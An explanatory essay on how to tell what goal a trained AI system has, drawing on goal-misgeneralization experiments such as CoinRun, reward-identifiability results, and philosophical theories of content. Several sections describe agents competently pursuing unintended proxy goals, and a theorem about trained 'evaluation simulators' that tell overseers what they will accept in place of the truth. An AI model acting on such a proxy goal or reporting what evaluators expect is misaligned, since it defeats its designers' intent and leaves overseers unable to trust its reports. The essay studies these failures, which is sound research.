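# What determines the goal of a trained AI system when its behaviour supports several readings

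## Learned objectives and how readings of them come apart

Most AI systems today are made by training. Engineers choose how to score what the system does, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system until the scores are high. Nobody writes a goal into the system, but people still describe it as having one, such as winning the game or helping the user. Usually several such descriptions fit everything the system did in training but imply different behaviour in new situations. AI safety researchers care which description is right because they want to know whether a capable system will pursue what its designers intended. Philosophers have long asked what makes a thought, word or signal about one thing rather than another, and the same question applies to goals.

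### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left edge, dodges monsters and obstacles, and reaches a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error steered by a numerical reward. (The final version appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the title most people cite.) Training covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, and the agents earned reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

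Counting coins is a poor way to measure how often this happens. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive on the way. In one level, the trained agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in view behind it.

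In a neater control, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind made the coin invisible (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). An agent trained in the ordinary way still earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been collecting coins only by bumping into them.

Varying the coin's position even occasionally in training changes the outcome considerably. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, and the agents skipped the coin and reached the end less often as this percentage rose. In a comment on the forum post about the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), the user adamShimi noted that even 2% cut these failures to about a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, and guessed that occasional displaced coins discourage an agent from simply going right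 before it is good enough to do anything more sophisticated. Shah and colleagues instead scattered coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere.

### What was the agent after?

Several readings of the agent's goal fit the training levels equally well, including the natural one, that it wanted to reach the end of the level rather than the coin. The table shows what behaviour to expect under each. Nobody ran the case in the last column, but it is included because testing the "reward" reading requires it.

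| Reading | Coin at the right-hand wall (training) | Coin moved to mid-level | Wall the agent can walk through | Coin at the wall, but reward paid at the left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes right | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes right |
| The right-hand wall | Goes right | Passes the coin, stays at the wall | Stays at the wall | Goes right |
| Moving right | Goes right | Passes the coin, pushes at the wall | Goes through | Goes right |
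| A coin at the wall | Goes right | Nothing satisfies it; may look at the wall | Likewise | Goes right |
| Reward | Goes right | Takes the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes left |
| Observed | Went right | Mostly passed the coin | Went through | Not tested |

Moving the coin counts against the first reading. It is much weaker evidence against the fourth, since an agent looking for a coin at the wall might well run to the wall and find none there. Koch and colleagues learned more from the walk-through wall. Their agents reached it 114 times and carried on to the right every time, which counts against the reading that their goal was the wall.

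In the same experiment, however, the agents' moves fit the goal "go right", while their estimates of future reward fit "get to the wall". These estimates came from the critic, an output separate from the one that chose moves. The training algorithm used them to improve the choice of moves, but the trained agents did not use them when acting. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was far higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In runs with the walk-through wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent crossed it.

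The reading "reward" is harder to test in CoinRun, because it predicts the same behaviour as "the coin" as long as the coin gives the reward. A different agent, studied by Shah and colleagues, provides some evidence. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and in training it had a partner that visited them in that order. When they substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its recent rewards. "Follow the partner" describes that behaviour better than "get reward" does.

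Koch and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. At test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, though half of the keys were useless to it. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The researchers described the objective it had learned as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests." adamShimi proposed another description of the same behaviour, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent goes on to open every chest when it does not get stuck on the pictures. Opening chests is secondary in the first description but half of the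 goal in the second, which treats the agent's behaviour as an odd ordering of the two tasks.

Reward in training did not distinguish between such readings, so something else must have tipped the agent towards one. Inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and a training algorithm to settle on some solutions before others, could have done so. One guess, from the forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, is that training favours goals that take fewer parameters to encode. Even if that is right, such goals need not seem simple to a human observer, and chance also plays a part. In another maze, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, as if its goal had been the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*,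 trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and traced the preference to the colour channel of the image that an agent used to detect its target. Which channel it used was arbitrary, and retraining by the same procedure with a different random seed could change the preference.

Agents can still have orderly preferences between things they were never trained to compare, which is part of the reason it is tempting to describe them as having goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of given shapes and colours, some of them on two different targets in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and used the scores to predict held-out choices, identifying the favoured object 89.73% of the time. Shape mattered more than colour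 in their mazes, and a preference acquired in the first stage of training tended to survive the second.

### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Training acts on the policy directly. A goal is a further description of the policy, and many policies can serve one goal. The *reward function* is the rule that scores behaviour during training. In CoinRun, a few lines of code can check whether the agent has touched the coin. No such check exists for whether an answer was helpful, so developers often use a *reward model*, a network trained on comparisons made by people or by another AI to produce the score that a reward function would give. Shah and colleagues imagine one for a coding assistant. Programmers say which of two proposed changes to a program is better, the reward model learns from their verdicts, and reinforcement learning then tunes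 the assistant towards high scores.

The *intended objective* is the goal the designers wanted the system to pursue, and the *learned objective* is the goal the trained system is said to pursue. A *proxy goal* matches the intended objective in training but diverges from it elsewhere. For example, reaching the wall is a proxy for getting the coin when the coin is always at the wall in training. Situations unlike those in training are *out of distribution*.

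*Goal misgeneralization* is competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, after training that rewarded the intended one. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent failed to generalize, but this was not goal misgeneralization because it wasn't competently pursuing another goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a useful check for competence. Its experiments identify "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and score policies on those levels by both goals. A policy that scores badly by the intended goal but well by the proxy has kept its skills.

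The reward function can also be at fault. If the designers pay for the wrong thing and get it, they have a problem of *misspecification*. In CoinRun they paid for the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, and the training levels failed to separate the coin from its location. (Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization differ over what to count as competence and as a goal.)

### Content, and what gives a state its content

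Philosophers call what a state, signal or goal is about its *content*. The content of a belief determines when the belief is true, and the content of a goal determines when the goal is satisfied. A state with content can *misrepresent*, meaning that it can be wrong by its own standard and not merely by an observer's. Suppose an agent in CoinRun has an internal signal that switches on at the right-hand wall, even in levels with no coin there. In those levels, the signal is wrong if it means "coin here", but if it means "wall here", it is wrong only by the designers' standard.

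A *theory of content*, which philosophers also call a *metasemantics*, explains which facts give a state its content. A dictionary gives the meaning of the English word "coin", while a theory of content tries to explain what it is about English speakers, their history or their dealings with coins that makes the word refer to coins. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers applies this distinction to AI systems, where the relevant facts may include the network's structure and activity as well as facts about its environment. Chalmers thinks it likely that at least partial theories are possible, covering some systems or some kinds of state, and that AI will be a good place to test them.

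Philosophers developed their theories for human minds and languages, which makes them difficult to borrow for AI. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that even a complete and correct theory for humans would not settle which of its features should carry over to a machine. They allow that different kinds of AI may need different theories.

### Finding out which goal, and what makes it that one

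Asking what an agent was after raises two questions that need different kinds of answer. One is how anyone could find out which goal a system has, and the other is what makes it true that the system has that goal.

A toy example from Shah and colleagues shows the first on its own. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by fitting three weights to her past choices, for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice once took a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4. Her actual weights are −1, −5 and −3, which give her choice a score of −7 − 3 = −10 and the alternative −4 − 5 − 3 = −12. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also give her choice the higher score, 9 against 1, and they fit the rest of her recorded choices as well. An assistant with those weights will look for expensive flights at night. The evidence here *underdetermines* the answer, meaning that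 there is a right answer but the evidence does not settle which one it is. Asking Alice to choose between a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would settle it.

Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for CoinRun. Their algorithm used the training data and some unrewarded exploration of the new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. This one bit of outside information was enough to choose between the candidates, but it reflected what the designers wanted and did not show which goal the original agent had pursued.

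The second question would remain even if we had all the evidence. We could log every weight and output of the agent whose moves fit "go right" while its critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and still disagree about which of these, if either, is the system's goal. A correct theory of content might pick one, or there might be *indeterminacy*, where no fact of any kind settles which answer is right. More testing can resolve underdetermination, where the available evidence fits several answers, but not indeterminacy. Underdetermination by behaviour also doesn't imply indeterminacy, because the relevant facts include the system's internals, its history and the people who use it.

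Writers on CoinRun easily slip between predicting what the agent will do and saying what its goal is. Koch and colleagues avoid this by saying that a system has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues require no inner representation of a goal, and accept that several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states without qualification that the agent "in fact" learns to go to the end of the level. That is mostly right as a forecast of where the agent will run, but a claim about its goal also needs an account of what would make that its goal. Looking inside the network does not remove this need. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing for them in a network's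 internal states.

The candidate accounts disagree about which facts determine a system's goal. According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what past selection favoured that state, or the mechanism behind it, for doing. For an AI system, selection means training. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it assigns. A use theory can base content on the role a state plays in the internal processing that leads to action, or on how a community of people uses the system and its signals. The remaining possibility is that at some point the facts don't settle the goal, and no single reading of it is right.

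## What behaviour alone leaves open

Three formal results show that watching a system indefinitely and recording everything it does without error might still not settle what its goal is. The results rest on different assumptions. Observing the system in more situations would resolve some of the ambiguities they identify, but one would remain even if the observer knew what the system would do in every possible situation.

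### Different rewards, same behaviour

Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward function. With *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers start from the behaviour and try to work out which reward function would explain it. They use it to study animals and to teach machines tasks from human demonstrations, and they can also apply it to trained AI systems.

In the usual mathematical setting, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each move earns a reward. A reward that arrives n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

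*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart even with unlimited data. It treats a source of evidence as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If the true reward function is R*, the observer sees f(R*) and cannot exclude any other R for which f(R) = f(R*). The evidence might be the agent's policy or people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and each leaves its own ambiguities.

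This ambiguity is often harmless. People usually want a reward function to compute something else from it, such as the best policy for a certain environment, and any candidate will do if they all give the same result. If g(R) is the result computed from a reward function R, the ambiguity is harmless when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The best-known way to change a reward function without changing behaviour is *potential shaping*. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the run ends, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

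R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The formula adds γΦ when the agent arrives at a state and subtracts Φ when it leaves one step later. After discounting, these terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. Every path from the same starting state therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

For example, suppose a corridor has three squares, s0, s1 and g. The agent can stay where it is or move one square in either direction, and the run ends at g. The reward is 1 for entering g and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.9. If Φ(s1) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the reward for moving from s0 to s1 becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. From s1, the reward becomes 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 for staying, −5 for going back to s0, and 1 − 5 = −4 for entering g.

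Someone who saw only these new numbers might well guess that the agent wants to reach s1 and would do a lot to avoid g. But entering g is still the best thing it can do from s1:

| Plan, starting from s1 | Total under the original reward | Total under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enter g at once | 1 | −4 |
| Wait one step, then enter g | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Go back to s0, return, then enter g | 0.81 | −4.19 |
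| Stay in s1 forever | 0 | −5 |

If the agent stays in s1 forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. It can't gain by going back and forth to collect the 4.5 either, because leaving s1 loses it 5 one step later, which is equivalent to losing exactly 4.5 now.

Agents with these two reward functions rank all the paths from any given square in the same way, so it seems more natural to say that they have the same goal than that they have different ones. On that view, potential shaping is compatible with the idea that behaviour reveals goals. It shows only that the sign and size of individual rewards are a poor guide to an agent's goal.

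An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If there were a penalty of 100 for going back from s1 to s0, the optimal policy would still be to go right, so a perfect agent's behaviour would show no trace of the penalty. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliably it chooses well, so it takes every action some of the time and better ones more often. With β = 10, such an agent in s1 would enter g about 2.7 times as often as it waited, because the values of those actions differ by 0.1. With the penalty, it would almost never move back to s0. Potential shaping would not change its behaviour, because it lowers the value of every action in s1 by 5 and so keeps the differences between them the same.

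Even for these agents, potential shaping stops being harmless once the reward function is put to work under different conditions. Suppose an observer infers the shaped reward from the corridor agent and gives it to a less patient system with γ = 0.5. Staying in s1 forever now costs only 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1, while entering g still costs 4, so the new system stays in s1. Under the original reward it would have gone to g. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the ambiguity "unproblematic" for Boltzmann-rational agents as long as the environment and discount rate stay fixed. But they prove that if the evidence cannot detect potential shaping, no method can guarantee the right optimal policy under any other discount rate, however close to the old one. (The exception is an environment where actions make no difference to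 what happens next.)

A change in how the environment works can cause a similar problem. For example, an action might lead to one of two rooms with equal probability. Only the average reward affects behaviour, so a reward of 1 in both rooms has the same effect as 11 in the first and −9 in the second. If the environment changes so that the action always leads to the second room, the first reward function gives 1 and the other gives −9. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the inferred reward could have any expected value. This problem disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, not on where the action leads, though potential shaping can still cause trouble.

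Watching the same agent in several environments can exclude candidate goals that fit its behaviour in any one of them, much as moving the coin in CoinRun distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the wall. The assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses is harder to remove. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can be wrong about β and still recover the correct ranking of policies, but cannot safely be wrong about anything else. If the observer instead assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead to a wrong ranking.

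These problems also affect people who audit language models. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained a language model to avoid toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward. They then tried to recover the reward by comparing the trained model's outputs with the original model's. They estimated a probability distribution over many reward functions, which narrowed as they added data. When they retrained the original model on the average of this distribution, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward works as a training signal in this setting. But the distribution covers only weighted sums of certain features of the text, and the method assumes a particular model of noisy choice. Even a very narrow distribution is therefore no evidence against reward functions that the method never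 considered.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

People are not Boltzmann-rational. They forget things, plan badly and let irrelevant numbers affect how much they will pay. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without already knowing how rational the person is. In their terms, a *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows all of π, which is what the person would do in every possible state.

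Even this excludes no reward function. Pick any R you like. There is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π, and together with R it accounts for everything the person does. In the other direction, the observer can build simple but silly explanations out of π itself. Let R_π pay 1 for doing what π does in a given state and 0 for doing anything else. In the corridor, where the agent always moves right, this gives three splits:

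- A rational planner with R_π. The agent likes moving right, and it always picks the action it likes best.
- An anti-rational planner with −R_π. The agent hates moving right, and it always picks the action it hates most.
- An indifferent planner with a reward of 0 everywhere. The agent doesn't care about anything and moves right regardless.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these splits degenerate. The splits predict the same move in every square as the ordinary explanation, that the agent plans sensibly and wants to reach g. Further observation can't distinguish between them because the observer already knows the whole policy. This makes the result worse than the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where observing an optimal agent in enough environments would settle almost everything about the rewards except their scale.

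Although these explanations all predict the same behaviour, anyone who wants to help the agent needs to know which is right. A helper who attributed −R_π to the corridor agent would try to stop it from moving right, while one who thought it indifferent wouldn't intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the helper adopts, the loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that the observer cannot rule out.

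The obvious reply is that the degenerate splits are contrived and that a sensible observer should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann take this seriously. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and then show that it does not help:

1. Any compatible pair (p, R) gives you π with one short extra instruction, namely to apply p to R. So π can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
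2. A short program can build each of the three degenerate splits from π. So they can't be much more complex than π.
3. It follows that the degenerate splits are themselves among the simplest compatible pairs, give or take a small constant.

A similar argument shows that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward together produce the observed behaviour, so do the negated planner and the negated reward, and negating both adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

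The argument fails in a strange programming language where the sensible explanation happens to have a very short name, so the result covers only languages where operations like flipping a sign are short to write. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't avoid the argument.

The sensible explanation of a human being may be more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main problem doesn't depend on it. If the sensible explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones,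 simplicity would still give no reason to choose it.

Suppose the corridor agent works by planning a route to g. The shortest program for its policy may then be one that plans a route to g. The shortest description of the degenerate "indifferent" split would contain that program too, with all of it labelled "planner" and "reward" left empty. So a preference for simplicity may be good for finding the mechanism that produces behaviour, but may still not determine which part of that mechanism to call the goal.

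According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *normative assumptions* fill the gap. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot supply them. People routinely agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions. The assumptions are normative because calling an action a mistake means judging it against a standard, which a record of behaviour doesn't include.

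Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, but their mathematics applies to any policy. With a trained AI system, people usually assume that the planner is competent. The definition of goal misgeneralization includes this assumption. Without it, an observer could equally say that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin but was very bad at getting it. Training gives some reason to assume competence, since it rewards competent behaviour, but that reason comes from the system's history, not from its current behaviour.

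### Honest answers and predicted verdicts

The remaining result concerns training rather than a finished policy. AI systems may come to know things that their developers can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, named after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is the problem of training a system to report its beliefs about such things honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that no training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

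One of their examples is a weather reporter, an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The report doesn't mention sunshine, but sunshine affects those measurements, so a capable system can make a good guess about whether the sun was out. The developers have only the same report, so they can reward the system for agreeing with their own best guess about the sun, but not for being right.

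In this framework, an *honest* answer gives the value to which the system itself assigns the highest probability, while a *truthful* answer gives the actual value. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. For a sufficiently capable system with enough information, the two answers are the same, so rewarding true answers looks like a reasonable way to train for honesty.

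Another policy, the *evaluation simulator*, earns the same reward by predicting what the evaluator will judge to be correct and saying that. As long as the evaluator is right, the simulator and the honest agent give identical answers. But suppose the wind gauge jams after training, so that every report reads "no wind", and the system learns of this but the evaluator doesn't. The honest agent ignores the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. The simulator says there is no wind, because someone relying on the report would accept that answer.

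The proof depends on a lemma about goals that training can't separate. Let U be the training objective and Ũ some other goal. The training environment is *ambiguous* between them if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose also that there is some new situation in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. By the lemma, if a training strategy could produce any of the agents that perform optimally in training, it could produce one that pursues Ũ in the new situation.

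To see why, suppose an agent pursues Ũ perfectly everywhere. Its behaviour in training is also optimal for U, because the environment is ambiguous between the two goals, so that behaviour gives the training strategy no basis for rejecting the agent. In the new situation the agent keeps its skills but performs very badly as measured by U, which is goal misgeneralization.

To get from the lemma to the theorem, Friedl and colleagues let U reward the answer most likely to be true and Ũ reward the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the environment is ambiguous between these goals. If the evaluator would be wrong in even one situation outside training, the goals reward different answers there, and the lemma applies.

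If the feedback contains mistakes that the system can learn to predict, a simulator, which gives the answer it expects to be judged correct, earns more reward than an honest agent. Every agent that performs optimally in training will then be a simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the system can't anticipate them, and its best guess at the verdict may still be its best guess at the truth.

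The lemma adds little to its premise, because if training may return any agent with a perfect record, it may return a bad one. The more substantial contribution is to show that honesty and simulation fit this pattern even when the feedback is perfect. The theorem concerns guarantees, however, and doesn't give the probability that a simulator will emerge. Real training algorithms have inductive biases that favour some agents over others that do equally well, and a bias towards honesty could make simulators rare. But developers can't tell from the training record which bias is present, because a bias towards simulation would leave the same record.

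The honest agent and the simulator behave differently in some situations, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate splits, which imply the same behaviour in every situation. If developers could put the system in a situation where they knew the truth and the system expected the evaluator to get it wrong, its answer would be evidence of which one they had trained. But they can't check the cases they care about most.

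Friedl and colleagues also simplify the problem by assuming that the system's model of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. This matters for questions about content because it takes for granted that the system has an internal variable that is about sunshine. They acknowledge that an advanced system might divide the world into quite different variables, and that it might then be unclear what an honest answer would be.

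### What behaviour does settle, and what else there is

Behaviour is still informative. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive the exact conditions under which an agent's past behaviour rules out an action in a new environment. They assume that the agent is competent, that the observer can see what it is trying to maximise, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its own actions in the environment where it is observed. Roughly, ruling out an action is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. Showing that a competent agent won't take some dangerous action is useful even if the observer doesn't know what the agent believes.

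Bellot and colleagues' bounds can also be too wide to help. In one example, they want to predict which of two treatments a medical AI will choose for patients whose blood pressure is held at a fixed level by another drug. They construct two models of the world that fit all the observations equally well. If the AI has internalised one model, it expects the treatments to score 0.8 and 0.2 on the outcome it is maximising and chooses the first treatment; if it has internalised the other, it expects 0.4 and 0.8 and chooses the second. So even when we know an AI's goal, we can be unable to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and therefore unable to predict what it will do next.

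These results all concern what follows from behaviour, together with assumptions about how the agent chooses or how training works. A system's internal workings, its training history or the people who use it could still distinguish between goals that fit its behaviour equally well. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal activity, to provide feedback in training, and their theorem doesn't rule this out.

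Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to question whether looking inside an agent reveals its goal. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls his bet, which fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, which favour her. Or she may be trying to seduce Bob, want him to win, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will. Now suppose we could read the algorithm in her head. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Knowing which algorithm she uses therefore seems to tell us which goal she has.

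But it does so only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. The label doesn't guarantee that, and the variables in a trained network have no labels. A variable might be about the cards because of how the rest of the system uses it, because training preserved it for tracking the cards, or because the people who rely on the system treat it as a report about the cards. Theories of content disagree about which of these facts determine what the variable represents.

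## The view that training history fixes the goal

A teleosemanticist would decide what Alice's variable represents by asking how it came to be there. If evolution or learning preserved the variable because it tracked her chance of winning, then it represents her chance of winning. An AI system's past consists mostly of training and is far better documented than any animal's. Developers can read the reward function, inspect the training levels and repeat the run with one thing changed.

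A training history also contains facts that a policy does not. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knew everything the corridor agent would do, yet could not rule out that it hates moving right and always does what it hates most. But suppose training preserved the habit of moving right because it led to g and so to reward. If a goal's content depends on such facts, nothing in the agent's past supports the idea that it has a goal of not moving right.

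### How a state can be wrong

The simplest rival view is that a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Much interpretability research works in roughly this way, looking for a pattern of network activity that appears if and only if some feature is present in the input. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue between John and Steve, explains why this causes trouble. In an example they tentatively credit to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The cow has caused the person's "horse" state. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "horse or cow at night", and the person has made no mistake because there is a cow outside.

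If a state represents whatever causes it, any apparent error just adds another item to the list of things it represents. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Counting only what causes the state in good conditions, such as daylight, could exclude the errors, but we would then need to explain what makes conditions good without mentioning what the state is supposed to be about.

CoinRun has the same problem. A signal that switches on at the right-hand wall correlates with both the wall and the coin across the training levels, but only with the wall when the coin is placed elsewhere. Whichever levels we choose to count, the correlation gives us no standard by which the signal could be wrong.

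Functions are more promising because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. If a state has the function of being on when there is a horse, it fails when it comes on for a cow.

### Where functions come from

Most teleosemanticists hold that a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping explains why we have hearts. "Selection for" is therefore a causal notion, and even when two effects always occur together, it's possible for only one of them to be the function. An effect can also help a thing persist without being its function. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats an old counterexample in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons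 anyone who tries to repair it, although poisoning people is not the leak's function.

Learning can do the same work as natural selection. The philosopher Fred Dretske described how a state can acquire content within one lifetime. A bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. It pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and forms a connection between the state and pecking. The connection forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and from then on the state represents them. Nicholas Shea also treats learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection. Both processes stabilise a feature because of what it does, and both produce systems that can achieve the same outcome in varied circumstances. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies Shea's idea to language models,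 with training as the history that determines what counts as success. (Designers' intentions are another possible source of function, but they raise separate questions about whose intentions count.)

Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of the history matters, and their usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat such things are often flies, so the frog gets fed. Some state inside the frog connects what it sees to the movement of its tongue, and the question is what that state represents.

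For Ruth Millikan, what the state means depends on its *consumers*, the systems that use it. She looks at past occasions when using the state helped frogs survive, and asks what had to be true for it to help. Frogs got a meal only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state means "frog food there". Karen Neander starts from the mechanism that *produces* the state, and asks what selection favoured it for responding to. A frog's eyes cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. Neander therefore thinks the state means "small, dark, moving thing there". If someone rolls an air-gun pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's theory, but on Neander's it represented the pellet correctly and the pellet happened not to be food.

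An invented case is even closer to CoinRun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, creatures that like seeing red and climb a hill each morning to see it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the taste for red spreads only for that reason. Pietroski says that kimu like red and may know nothing about snorf. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means that there are no snorf around, yet the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and says that the kimu represent that there are fewer snorf in that direction.

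### Training as a kind of selection

Butlin identifies five elements that natural selection and learning share, and they fit CoinRun quite well:

| Element | Natural selection | CoinRun training |
|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
| An environment | The habitat | The game levels |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions a generation faces | Images of the screen |
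| Outputs that affect the environment | What the organisms do | Moves |
| Feedback that determines which features persist | Numbers of offspring | Reward, together with the next image |

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), point out that natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction that improves the score. They argue that this doesn't matter, because both processes give a clear sense of what the system is supposed to do and when it is doing it abnormally. A more important difference may be that training usually modifies a single network instead of choosing among rivals. Some philosophers already allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Justin Garson's proposal that a process counts as selection if it retains some features and loses others, even if nothing reproduces.

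So far this shows only that trained systems have functions, and Butlin thinks a goal requires more. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures with one of 1,000 categories. Training preserved the pattern of activity that correlates with pandas because it led to the label "panda". That meets Dretske's conditions for agency, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin thinks that AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but no goals.

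What AlexNet lacks is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. In *supervised learning*, the method that produced it, the feedback gives the correct answer for the current input, and the next input doesn't depend on what the system did. In reinforcement learning, a move changes what the system sees next and what it can earn later. A good move may therefore earn nothing by itself. Butlin illustrates this with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

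R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state.

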